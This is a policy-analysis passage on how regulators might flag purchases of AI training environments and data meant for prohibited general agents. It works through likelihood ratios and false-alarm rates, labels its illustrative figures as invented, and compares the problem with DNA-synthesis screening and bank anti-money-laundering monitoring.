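Dagher's proposal, published by Lawfare, contains the closest thing to a legal definition of this trade. It builds on the Data Security Program, Justice Department rules that restrict the sale of Americans' bulk personal data to China. Those rules exclude data that does not relate to an individual, which leaves out much of what AI developers buy. Dagher wants a new executive order and a new rule on "covered AI development services". The rule would list categories of data, from reasoning traces written by experts to RL environments, and an agency would keep the list up to date.

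The rule would cover data that a vendor supplies as a service, designed to a customer's specification. It would not cover open-source environments or public datasets. Dagher limits the rule this way partly so that it would survive a First Amendment challenge, and partly because the emergency-powers law behind the programme exempts "informational materials" from direct regulation.

This definition would be too broad for a tools-only rule because it would cover both reasoning traces and simulated companies, although the traces might train a model that only answers questions. It might also be too narrow. Forbes BiH's account of the investigation, *Isti dobavljači rade za OpenAI i Kinu*, reports that some of the Chinese contracts involve standardised datasets that vendors can sell to several buyers. Such a dataset is not public, but the vendor did not design it for the customer, so a lawyer could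 argue that the rule doesn't cover it.

An agency with power over the categories could define narrower ones, such as environments with tasks that take a skilled person more than a day. The proposal would also make a vendor liable for ignoring obvious signs of who its customer is and what the data will train. Under a tools-only rule, regulators would have to tell vendors which signs count, and the four features are the natural candidates.

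Existing disclosure laws appear to offer little help. California's AB 2013, passed in 2024, requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data, and the European Union's AI Act requires one from providers of general-purpose models. Both focus on where the data came from. Under the California law, for example, developers must state whether they bought or licensed their datasets, and providers use the EU's template to report what types of content their private datasets contain. As first adopted, neither the law nor the template seems to have a field for stored state, verifiers, task length or computer-use traces, though later amendments or guidance could add one. A single order would also be hard to pick out of a summary that covers all of a model's training data.

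### Contract size, exclusivity, domains and repeat orders

Barber and Denain report that contracts are often worth six or seven figures per quarter, and one founder told them that seven figures or more was common. At the usual price of $200 to $2,000 per task, the furniture company's 400 invoice tasks would cost $80,000 to $800,000, so even a very narrow product can require a six-figure contract. A threshold of several million dollars would mostly pick out large laboratories, which buy material for every purpose.

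Exclusivity multiplies the price by four or five. ChinaTalk reports that American laboratories pay this premium to keep their training methods confidential and to stop Chinese competitors from buying the same product. A laboratory could want the same protection for a set of function calls that gives its model an advantage. An insurer would probably insist on it for tasks built from its own claims files, whatever it was training. Exclusivity is therefore likely to be about as common in lawful orders as in prohibited ones.

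A non-exclusive order can be harder to interpret than an exclusive one. ChinaTalk mentions reports that Chinese laboratories buy exactly the same products as Anthropic and OpenAI because they then know the data is good. If two laboratories buy the same simulated office, one to test finished models and the other to train a general agent, it is impossible to tell from the product description which laboratory has which purpose. A custom order is more informative because the buyer had to write down what it wanted.

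The number of domains, or subject areas, should be more useful than price or exclusivity, since a general agent has to work in many of them. But a single order may not show the full range. A researcher at one of the newer laboratories told Barber and Denain that skills "should not be disparate tasks" and that tasks should draw on common skills. A developer that followed this advice might buy bookkeeping and auditing tasks in spring, then contract review and legal research in autumn. Each order on its own would look like the start of a narrow product. The count also depends on how a monitor defines a domain, because banking, insurance, tax and payroll could be counted as four domains or grouped as finance.

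Repeat orders would reveal some of this breadth. Dagher describes laboratories that try out a purchase, find what their model still can't do, and return for new simulated workplaces, better grading or more experts. Lawful buyers have the same reason to return, and ChinaTalk points out that a product loses value as models improve, so the number of orders alone reveals little. The changes between orders matter more. If the furniture company asks for better grading of the same invoices, it is refining one product, but if it returns for payroll tasks, then contracts, then recruitment, a monitor has reason to ask what it is building.

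### What a likelihood ratio measures

Some of these details are clearly more informative than others, and a likelihood ratio expresses the difference as a number:

```
                     share of prohibited orders with the feature
likelihood ratio  =  -------------------------------------------
                     share of lawful orders with the feature
```

A ratio of 1 means the feature is equally common in both kinds of order, so finding it is not evidence either way. A ratio of 2 doubles the odds that an order is prohibited, but those odds may have been very low to begin with if prohibited orders are rare.

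Nobody has measured these ratios for training data, so every number in this example is invented. Suppose that 90 percent of prohibited orders include containers, compared with 45 percent of lawful ones. Containers then have a likelihood ratio of 2. Suppose also that among orders with containers, 95 percent of prohibited ones and 90 percent of lawful ones include verifiers. Among orders without containers, 10 percent of prohibited ones and 15 percent of lawful ones include verifiers.

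Across all orders, verifiers appear in 86.5 percent of the prohibited ones and 48.75 percent of the lawful ones, a ratio of about 1.8. Counting the orders that have both features gives a different ratio from the figure of about 3.5 obtained by multiplying the two features' separate ratios.

| The order includes | Of 2,000 prohibited orders | Of 2,000 lawful orders | True ratio | Product of the separate ratios |
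|---|---|---|---|---|
| Containers and verifiers | 1,710 | 810 | 2.1 | 3.5 |
| Containers only | 90 | 90 | 1.0 | 0.53 |
| Verifiers only | 20 | 165 | 0.12 | 0.32 |
| Neither | 180 | 935 | 0.19 | 0.05 |

The true ratio for both features is 2.1, barely more than for containers alone. Multiplication counts much of the same evidence twice, because an order with containers nearly always has verifiers too, whatever its purpose. The correct calculation asks how much the second feature adds once the monitor has seen the first:

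```
ratio for containers                        0.90 / 0.45  =  2.00
ratio for verifiers, given containers       0.95 / 0.90  =  1.06
ratio for both together                     2.00 × 1.06  =  2.11
```

Some of the errors make orders look less suspicious. An order with containers but no verifiers is equally common in both groups, but multiplication would make it look like evidence of a lawful purpose. An order with neither feature would look about four times less suspicious than it should.

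Real orders probably have this kind of overlap. Every task comes with a verifier, and Barber and Denain report that vendors often deliver the environment as a container, so a buyer that orders tasks for a model to practise in software will usually get both a verifier and a container. The overlap is partial, because most mathematics problems need a verifier but no environment, and the environments on Prime Intellect's hub use a lighter format than a standard container.

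One rare feature can be stronger evidence than several common ones. Suppose that a set of linked office programs appears in 50 percent of prohibited orders and 5 percent of lawful ones, a ratio of 10. If every order for such a set also includes containers and verifiers, orders with all three features still make up 50 percent of the prohibited group and 5 percent of the lawful one, so the combined ratio is also 10. Multiplying by the earlier 2.1 would give 21, although the monitor would have learned nothing new from the containers or the verifiers.

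Two features together can also be stronger evidence than the product of their separate ratios. Suppose that 60 percent of prohibited orders and 20 percent of lawful ones include tasks of six hours or more, and that the same percentages include tasks from many occupations. Each feature has a ratio of 3, and multiplying them gives 9. But lawful orders with long tasks may mostly be for coding products, while lawful orders that cover many occupations may mostly contain short tasks for office assistants. If only 2 percent of lawful orders have both features, compared with 45 percent of prohibited ones, the true ratio is 22.5. A monitor that multiplied the separate ratios would underrate orders with both features, which most deserve attention.

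### Which features are likely to be worth most

This ranking is a judgement based on what each feature does in training and who else has a use for it. It assumes a rule against agents that are both general and autonomous.

| Rank | Feature | Why agent training calls for it | Lawful orders that may also have it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Long, whole jobs from many unrelated occupations | A general agent has to do them all, while most single products do not | Broad tests, and firms that train narrow models for many clients |
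| 2 | Recordings of whole jobs across unrelated programs | They show how to carry work from one program to another | Broad tests of computer use |
| 3 | State that lasts from one simulated day to the next | A model with continuing duties has to live with its earlier actions | Assistants that remember regular customers |
| 4 | Long tasks in one field | Practice near the intended length usually helps | Coding agents and demanding tests |
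| 5 | Linked applications | Office work moves between programs | Coding assistants with a code host, planner and chat program |
| 6 | A minimum pass rate and hidden tests | They suit RL, which can train an agent | RL for mathematics, function calling or safety |
| 7 | A single container, verifier or cloned application | An agent needs somewhere to practise and a score | Nearly every kind of buyer |

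Persistent state, which carries over from one simulated day to the next, may have the highest ratio of all the features. It ranks third because probably few orders ask for it yet. A feature found in 2 percent of prohibited orders and 0.1 percent of lawful ones would have a ratio of 20, but a monitor that relied on it would miss 98 percent of prohibited orders. Requests for whole jobs from many occupations should be much more common, because a developer of general agents needs that range somewhere in its training.

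Long tasks in a single field rank lower because programmers already give coding products hours of work. A set of short recordings in one spreadsheet program would rank near the bottom, with single containers.

The commercial terms would mostly supplement the evidence from the goods. A series of orders that spreads into new occupations would be further evidence of the top feature, and might be the only evidence of it if the buyer splits up its purchases. Contract size could help a monitor choose which orders to read first, but exclusivity probably deserves no weight.

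The features would rank differently under other rules. Under Cohen and colleagues' ban on capable long-term planning agents, task length would rank first and the range of occupations would be much less useful as evidence. Under a rule that permitted only non-agentic systems, even a single container with tasks could be good evidence.

### Measuring the ratios

To replace this judgement with numbers, researchers would need a sample of real orders whose purposes they knew. No tools-only rule is in force yet, so they would have to choose a wording for one, find out what each buyer trained, and decide whether the rule would have prohibited the order. They could label the same orders under several wordings with little extra work.

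The labels should come from the buyers' training records, because vendors' knowledge and customers' declarations are unreliable evidence of how the goods were used. Purchases that a laboratory pools across products would need a mixed-use label. The researchers could calculate each ratio twice, once with mixed-use orders counted as prohibited and once with those orders excluded, to see how much the ratio changes.

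One team should record the features from the contracts and specifications while another assigns the labels from the training records, and neither should see the other's work. Otherwise, someone who notices day-long tasks in an order might be more likely to label it prohibited. Task length would then appear to predict the label partly because knowing the task length had influenced the labeling.

The choice of lawful orders would affect the result even more. If researchers compared orders for simulated companies with orders for simple function-calling files, almost every feature would seem to distinguish the two very well. The sample has to include the difficult cases in realistic proportions: coding agents, broad tests, firms that train models for clients, and companies automating one workflow. It should also include foreign buyers, whose number may grow. Osawa reports in *Mercor Plans Asia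 Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* that Mercor plans to open an office in Asia and seek more clients there, including Chinese model developers.

A few dozen orders would not be enough to estimate these ratios. Researchers would expect to find the feature with a true ratio of 10 in 50 of 100 prohibited orders and 5 of 100 lawful ones, and the 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio would run from about 4 to 24. With 400 orders of each kind, it would run from about 6 to 16. Combinations of features are harder to measure. If only 2 percent of lawful orders combine long tasks with many occupations, a sample of 400 would contain about eight such orders. Four features that are each present or absent can combine in 16 ways, and some of those combinations might never appear in the sample.

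The market may not be large enough to supply such a sample quickly. If 35 specialist vendors had three customers each and signed one contract per customer every quarter, they would sign 420 contracts a year. Many of the contracts would also come from the same few buyers. Roko's Basilisk puts Mercor's gross revenue in the first half of 2026 at $614 million, about 91 percent of it from a handful of model developers. A hundred orders from one laboratory may mostly reflect that laboratory's purchasing habits, so they provide less information than a hundred orders from different buyers. Researchers would need to group orders by buyer when calculating the margin of error, and to seek out small buyers.

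They could also group each buyer's orders by project over a year. This would reduce the number of cases further but capture repeat orders and applications bought separately.

Researchers could start more cheaply with public collections. They could record which environments on Prime Intellect's hub and which free training sets have features such as containers, verifiers and long tasks, then count how often those features occur together. The counts would give a first estimate of the overlap but not likelihood ratios, because anyone can download the same collection for a lawful or a prohibited purpose.

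## How many alarms would be false

Even with well-measured likelihood ratios, a monitor couldn't estimate how many of its alarms were true without knowing how many buyers broke a tools-only rule. If most companies obeyed it, the monitor would be looking for a few violators among many lawful buyers.

### Rates and counts

Suppose a monitor looks at each buyer's orders over a year and decides whether to flag the buyer. Its *detection rate* is the share of violators it flags, and its *false-alarm rate* is the share of lawful buyers it flags. *Precision* is the share of flagged buyers that are violators. An inspector with a list of flagged companies needs to know the precision, which Bayes' rule gives from the other two rates and the number of buyers of each kind:

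```
true alarms   =  violators × detection rate
false alarms  =  lawful buyers × false-alarm rate

                      true alarms
precision     =  --------------------------
                 true alarms + false alarms
```

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) applies this arithmetic to software that detects computer break-ins. Its example is a small network that writes a million log records a day and suffers two attempted break-ins, each leaving traces in about ten records. A detector that caught all 20 of those records and had a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 would also flag about 10 harmless ones, so two-thirds of its alarms would be real. If it caught only 70 percent of the 20, its precision would still be 58 percent. But with 100 false alarms a day and at most two real ones, precision would be about 2 percent, and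 Axelsson expected that the person on duty would soon ignore all the alarms.

He concluded that the false-alarm rate limits such a system far more than the detection rate does. His numbers were assumptions about a hypothetical network, but the argument applies wherever violators are rare.

### A market of 200 buyers

The table compares a loose test with a strict profile, using invented rates and an invented market of 200 buyers, one of which is training a prohibited agent. Nobody has counted how many buyers the real market has or how many of them are training prohibited agents. The loose test might flag any buyer of containers with verifiers, while the strict profile might require long, whole jobs from many unrelated occupations.

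| Test | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | True alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose test | 90% | 60% | 0.9 | 119 | 0.7% |
| Strict profile | 60% | 10% | 0.6 | 20 | 3% |
| Strict profile, after a ban stops most lawful buyers placing such orders | 60% | 1% | 0.6 | 2 | 23% |

The numbers of true alarms are averages. If a market has one violator and the detection rate is 60 percent, the monitor catches the violator in an average of six out of ten such markets. These detection rates apply only to violators that place orders, because the monitor raises no alarm for material that is never bought.

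The loose test is nearly useless by itself, because it flags 120 of the 200 buyers and would miss the violator one time in ten. The strict profile flags about 20 companies. Each is probably lawful, but is about six times as likely to be the violator as a buyer picked at random.

Improving the strict profile's detection rate would help less than reducing its false alarms. If the profile caught every violator, its precision would rise only to 4.8 percent. Halving the false-alarm rate to 5 percent, with detection still at 60 percent, would raise precision to 5.7 percent. For half of the alarms to be true, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to 0.3 percent, or about 1 lawful buyer in 330.

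The third row comes closer to that because the lawful buyers have changed what they buy. One percent of 199 is about two companies, so nearly all the lawful buyers must have stopped placing orders that fit the profile. Whether they do depends first on the wording of the rule. If a law forbade only agents that match top experts in nearly all kinds of work, laboratories could still lawfully buy day-long office tasks for weaker agents, and the false-alarm rate might stay near 10 percent. If it forbade every general office agent, most of those orders would have no lawful purpose.

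Testers would still need the material under either wording. Ten testing institutes and evaluation companies would make up 5 percent of the lawful buyers, and even if they were the only false alarms, precision would fall to less than 6 percent. To get back to the figures in the third row, a regulator would have to register these testers and treat their orders separately.

The third row also assumes that companies comply. If ten of the 200 buyers kept training prohibited agents and the other 190 had a false-alarm rate of 10 percent, the strict profile would flag six violators and 19 lawful buyers. Its precision would be 24 percent, almost the same as in the third row, but here the reason would be that violations were common. A regulator that saw precision rise after a ban would therefore need to find out whether lawful orders had fallen or violations had increased.

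A remaining violator would also have a reason to make its orders look ordinary. If doing so reduced the detection rate in the third row from 60 to 20 percent, precision would fall from 23 to 9 percent.

### Thirty orders a year

These rates apply to a buyer's whole year, but a monitor might test each order as it arrives. A false-alarm rate of 2 percent per order sounds low. For a lawful buyer with 30 independent orders, however, the chance of at least one alarm is 45 percent:

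```
1 − 0.98^30  =  0.45
```

Thirty orders a year is plausible for a large laboratory. A laboratory that signed a contract with each of a dozen vendors every quarter would place 48. A furniture company that placed one order a year would have only a 2 percent chance of a false alarm, so most false alarms would fall on the biggest buyers. To keep the annual chance of a false alarm at 10 percent for a buyer that places 30 orders, the monitor would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.35 percent per order.

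If each of the 199 lawful buyers placed 30 independent orders a year, the monitor would raise about 119 false alarms a year, spread over about 90 companies. Real orders are unlikely to be independent, since a company that needs long office tasks for a lawful product will probably order them repeatedly. In the extreme case, where either all of a buyer's orders raise an alarm or none do, there would still be about 119 false alarms, but they would all come from four companies. An inspector could then settle most of the alarms with four investigations.

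The monitor could also wait for more than one alarm before acting. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the same dilemma in computer security, where acting on every alarm is expensive when attackers are rare, but ignoring alarms makes the system useless. It therefore analyses policies that wait before responding. The next table shows the effect of waiting for more alarms in the invented market if the violator places ten prohibited orders, each with an independent 20 percent chance of an alarm.

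| Alarms needed in a year | Lawful buyers flagged, of 199 | Chance of flagging the violator | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 89% | 1% |
| 2 | 24 | 62% | 2.5% |
| 3 | 4 | 32% | 7% |

Waiting for a third alarm spares nearly all lawful buyers, but the monitor then misses the violator about two times in three. A developer might also finish training before its third alarm.

### What DNA screening measures

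Companies that make DNA to order already screen what customers order, because some sequences could help someone produce a dangerous virus or toxin. In *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis*, Baum, Berlips and colleagues (2026) tested their own system, SecureDNA, on more than 150,000 sequences that customers had ordered from companies in the United States, Europe and China. It matched 0.85 percent of the sequences to a controlled organism or a human virus and would have refused 0.272 percent, or about 400.

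The researchers checked the matches by hand and judged 30 of the refusals wrong, about 1 for every 5,000 sequences ordered. All 30 involved related viruses or laboratory mutants missing from the public database the system relies on.

By that count, about 93 percent of the refusals were correct. This figure is not comparable with the strict profile's 3 percent, because a refusal counts as correct here if the sequence is controlled, even if a vaccine laboratory ordered it for approved research. Baum and colleagues estimate that worldwide use would produce about 50 legitimate requests for controlled sequences each day and about 4 mistaken refusals. Under a tools-only rule, a false alarm is a flagged lawful customer. By that definition, nearly all 54 would be false alarms.

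The same gap could appear with training data. A monitor might find every order for day-long tasks from 30 occupations, make no mistakes about what was ordered, and still be wrong about almost every buyer.

DNA companies check the customer separately to close this gap. Kane and Parker (2024), in *Screening State of Play*, interviewed 18 companies and other organisations in the field. Typically, a person reviews each flagged order, and the company then asks the customer for an export licence or for evidence of a legitimate use and suitable safety procedures. Very few had a defined procedure for reporting a suspicious order to the police. Many said they had never needed one, and those that had reported an order had done so only once or twice. The sample probably overrepresents careful companies, since 56 were invited and the least careful had reason to decline.

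SecureDNA would automate part of this check. A biosafety officer approves a laboratory's work on a particular virus and signs an electronic exemption, which the laboratory attaches to its orders. A tools-only regulator could issue similar exemptions to testers or to makers of permitted products. One DNA company that Kane and Parker interviewed also skips the follow-up when a customer reorders a sequence the company has already cleared, but follows up again if the customer orders a different dangerous sequence. Clearing a buyer for one project would avoid many repeated false alarms where laboratories order every quarter.

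The first step of DNA screening is easier than the first step of monitoring training data would be, because software can compare a DNA sequence with a list of dangerous sequences. No such list exists for training environments, and two simulated offices that teach the same skills may have no files in common. It is also easier to enforce an exemption for a virus that a laboratory keeps under its own safety rules than for tasks bought for testing, because the buyer could copy those tasks into a training run.

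Volume makes DNA screening harder than screening data purchases. The estimate of 4 mistakes a day implies about 20,000 sequences a day, far too many for people to read. Two hundred data buyers who each placed 30 orders a year would place 6,000 in total, so inspectors could at least read the contracts.

### What bank monitoring measures

Payments resemble training data more closely, since criminals and honest customers use the same money. Banks use software to flag unusual payments. Staff review the alerts, and the bank sends the authorities reports on any payments that still look suspicious.

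The Bank Policy Institute's *Getting to Effectiveness* surveyed 19 American banks. In 2017, the banks reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed more than 640,000 reports, so about 4 percent of alerts led to a report. At the banks that kept track, police or other investigators followed up a median of 4 percent of reports. If that share held for all 19 banks, investigators followed up about 1 alert in 625. The institute represents banks, which want lighter reporting duties. Also, a report that wasn't followed up wasn't necessarily wrong.

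Academic papers quote similar figures. *Anti-Money Laundering Alert Optimization Using Machine Learning with Graphs* (2021) cites false-positive rates of around 95 to 98 percent, and *Fighting Money Laundering with Statistics and Machine Learning* (2022) says the rate can exceed 98 percent. Both use the term for the share of alerts that are false. By that definition, the strict profile has a false-positive rate of 97 percent, although it flags only 10 percent of lawful buyers. A regulator comparing systems would have to check whether a published rate is the share of alerts that are false or the share of lawful buyers who are flagged.

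FIU-the Netherlands, the national unit that receives reports about transactions, got more than 3 million of them in 2025 and declared 92,043 transactions suspicious, according to its *2025 Annual review* (2026). Fixed thresholds, such as a credit card payment above €15,000, triggered about 60 percent of the reports. People filed the other 40 percent, with a written explanation, because they judged that a payment looked wrong.

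Threshold reports made up only 12 to 19 percent of the suspicious transactions, depending on how the analysts came to examine them. Together, these figures imply that analysts declared about 7 percent of the judgement-based reports suspicious, but only about 0.7 percent of the threshold reports. This tenfold difference is rough, because analysts may declare a payment suspicious in a later year than the report, and some institutions put 100 payments into one report while others file 100 separate reports. Analysts also have more reason to open a report that includes an explanation, which probably accounts for some of the difference.

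For training data, this suggests that a vendor's written explanation of why an order seems odd could be more useful than an automatic limit on price or task length. However, the comparison makes vendors seem better informed than they are, because a bank sees the payments its customer makes and receives, while a vendor often can't see what happens to its goods after delivery.

Fixed limits can also produce more and more reports as conditions change. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, a threshold set in 1972. GAO, Congress's audit office, calculated that adjusting it for inflation would have raised it to about $72,880 by 2023 and cut the number of reports by at least 90 percent in every year since 2014. Investigators looked at only a small percentage of the reports. A limit on task length would probably become outdated much faster than the cash threshold.

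| System | Items flagged | Confirmed at the next step | What "confirmed" means |
|---|---|---|---|
| SecureDNA test | 0.27% of ordered sequences | 93% | The sequence is controlled |
| 19 American banks, 2017 | About 16 million alerts | 4% | The bank filed a report |
| Dutch reports, 2025 | Over 3 million reports | About 3% | Analysts declared a transaction suspicious |
| Strict profile, invented | About 20 of 200 buyers | 3% | The buyer is a violator |

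The strict profile's precision, which is an invented figure, is therefore close to what banks achieve. But the bank figures count alerts that ended in suspicion of a crime, so the share that lead to a proven crime must be lower.

A tools-only monitor would have some advantages over a bank. It would watch hundreds of companies instead of millions of customers, and each order would come with a contract describing the goods. But banks can learn what laundering looks like from decades of past cases, while the monitor would have no cases to learn from because no one has yet violated a tools-only rule.

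Bank reports are useful even though most lead nowhere, because investigators search them later. FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), from the US Treasury bureau that collects the reports, counts 4.8 million suspicious activity reports. The tax service's criminal branch began only 11.7 percent of that year's new investigations from a filing of any kind, but the main subject appeared in at least one filing in 88.6 percent of them. In the Netherlands, just over half of the suspicious transactions concerned people who were already suspects. A regulator might similarly keep weak alarms about data purchases on file and search them when a whistleblower names a company.

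It is unclear how much crime this reporting prevents. GAO (2024) found that the American government doesn't collect comprehensive data on financial crime across its agencies, which makes it hard to know whether the work is effective. A tools-only regulator could avoid that problem by recording from the start what happened after each alarm.

### Reading the tasks

A second check can remove many false alarms before they do much harm. Suppose inspectors read a sample of tasks from every buyer that the strict profile flags, and that the sample looks like prohibited agent training for 80 percent of flagged violators and 8 percent of flagged lawful buyers. The check then has a likelihood ratio of 10. Of the 19.9 lawful buyers, about 1.6 remain, along with 0.48 of a violator on average, and precision rises from 3 to 23 percent:

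```
odds before the check   0.6 / 19.9     =  0.030
odds after the check    0.030 × 10     =  0.30
precision               0.30 / 1.30    =  23%
```

The two steps together catch fewer violators, 48 percent instead of 60, because the inspectors clear one in five of the violators they examine. If the same check followed the loose test, inspectors would have to read samples from 120 companies and would still flag about ten lawful buyers, with a precision of only 7 percent.

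A ratio of 10 requires evidence that the first test didn't use, so finding the day-long tasks that the contract already mentioned would add almost nothing. Inspectors would learn more from the instructions and files, which could show, for example, whether the tasks all concern one client's claims process or make up the work of a whole company.

The sample also has to be large enough to include a task that reveals the order's purpose. If 5 percent of the tasks in an order would reveal it, a random sample of 30 tasks has a 79 percent chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of 60 has a 95 percent chance. Reading 60 tasks from each of 20 buyers, at 15 minutes a task, would take 300 hours. That is a modest amount of work for a regulator, though the readers would need to understand 30 occupations.

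Banks' experience suggests that software alone would struggle to reach a likelihood ratio of 10. *Tracking financial crime through code and law* (2025) reports that a model tested at DNB Bank in Norway reduced manual reviews by 51 percent and detected 80 percent of suspicious cases. If nearly all the reviews concerned innocent payments, the model kept about 49 percent of those reviews and 80 percent of the suspicious cases, a likelihood ratio of about 1.6. A check that good would raise the strict profile's precision from 3 to about 5 percent.

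*Machine Learning in Transaction Monitoring* (2022) describes another bank that tested software to close the lowest-scoring alerts automatically and had a dedicated team evaluate the closed alerts. A tools-only regulator would similarly need to read samples from the buyers its second check had cleared. Otherwise, it would not know how many of them were violators.

A further check could use the buyer's training records, which show how it used what it bought. If this check also had a ratio of 10, independent of the earlier evidence, precision would rise from 23 to 75 percent. But it would be the most intrusive check for buyers that turned out to be lawful.

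### The cost of a false alarm and the cost of a miss

Labour is the main cost for banks. The 19 banks in the Bank Policy Institute survey employed more than 14,000 people and spent about $2.4 billion on these duties. That is about $150 for every alert they reviewed, although the $2.4 billion also covers other work. Banking Exchange's *FinCEN Underestimates Time Required to File Suspicious Activity Report* describes another of the institute's surveys, in which banks said each suspicious activity report took 21.41 hours, compared with an official estimate of 1.98.

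DNA companies have had similar problems. Diggans and Leproust (2019), who worked for the DNA maker Twist Bioscience, wrote in *Next Steps for Access to Safe, Secure DNA Synthesis* that false positives set a minimum cost for accepting new customers, and that interpreting flagged sequences generally took someone with a doctorate in bioinformatics. Many of the companies Kane and Parker interviewed still considered the cost reasonable compared with the cost of producing a dangerous sequence. A few said the time spent on human review was the largest part of it.

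Buyers of training data would probably care more about confidentiality than about the labour. A set of tasks shows what a developer wants its next model to do, and combining orders from many vendors would reveal even more. Diggans and Leproust faced this problem when they considered pooling DNA companies' order data to detect suspicious patterns. They wanted a trusted third party to run the system without revealing the sequences, how much each company sold or which orders it had accepted.

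SecureDNA achieves much of this with cryptography. It scrambles short pieces of each sequence before comparing them with a scrambled list, so a search with no matches reveals to the database little more than the order's length. A regulator could use the method to check whether two laboratories had bought the same standard dataset. But it depends on exact matches, so a person would still have to read custom tasks to judge what they were for. Inspectors could limit the exposure by reading samples at the vendor's office and taking away only their conclusion.

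The strict profile produces about 33 false alarms for each violator it catches. As a rough guide, it is worth using if a missed violation does more than 33 times as much harm as a false alarm. Moving from the strict profile to the loose test catches an extra 0.3 of a violator and adds about 100 false alarms, or about 330 for each additional violator. That move is therefore worth making if a missed violation does more than about 330 times as much harm as a false alarm, which is ten times the threshold for the strict profile.

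This comparison depends heavily on what happens after an alarm. If an alarm leads only to a private reading of sample tasks, at a cost of $50,000 including the buyer's time, the strict profile pays for itself when a miss would cost more than about $1.7 million, and moving to the loose test pays for itself when a miss would cost more than about $17 million. If an alarm instead stops the order and delays a lawful laboratory's training at a cost of $20 million, those thresholds rise to about $660 million and $6.6 billion.

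Someone who expects a prohibited agent to cause a catastrophe could accept even the larger false-alarm figures, provided inspectors examined the hundredth alarm as carefully as the first. Axelsson expected people to stop responding long before that. Beyond some number of alarms, a test that flags more purchases could catch fewer violators and burden more lawful buyers.
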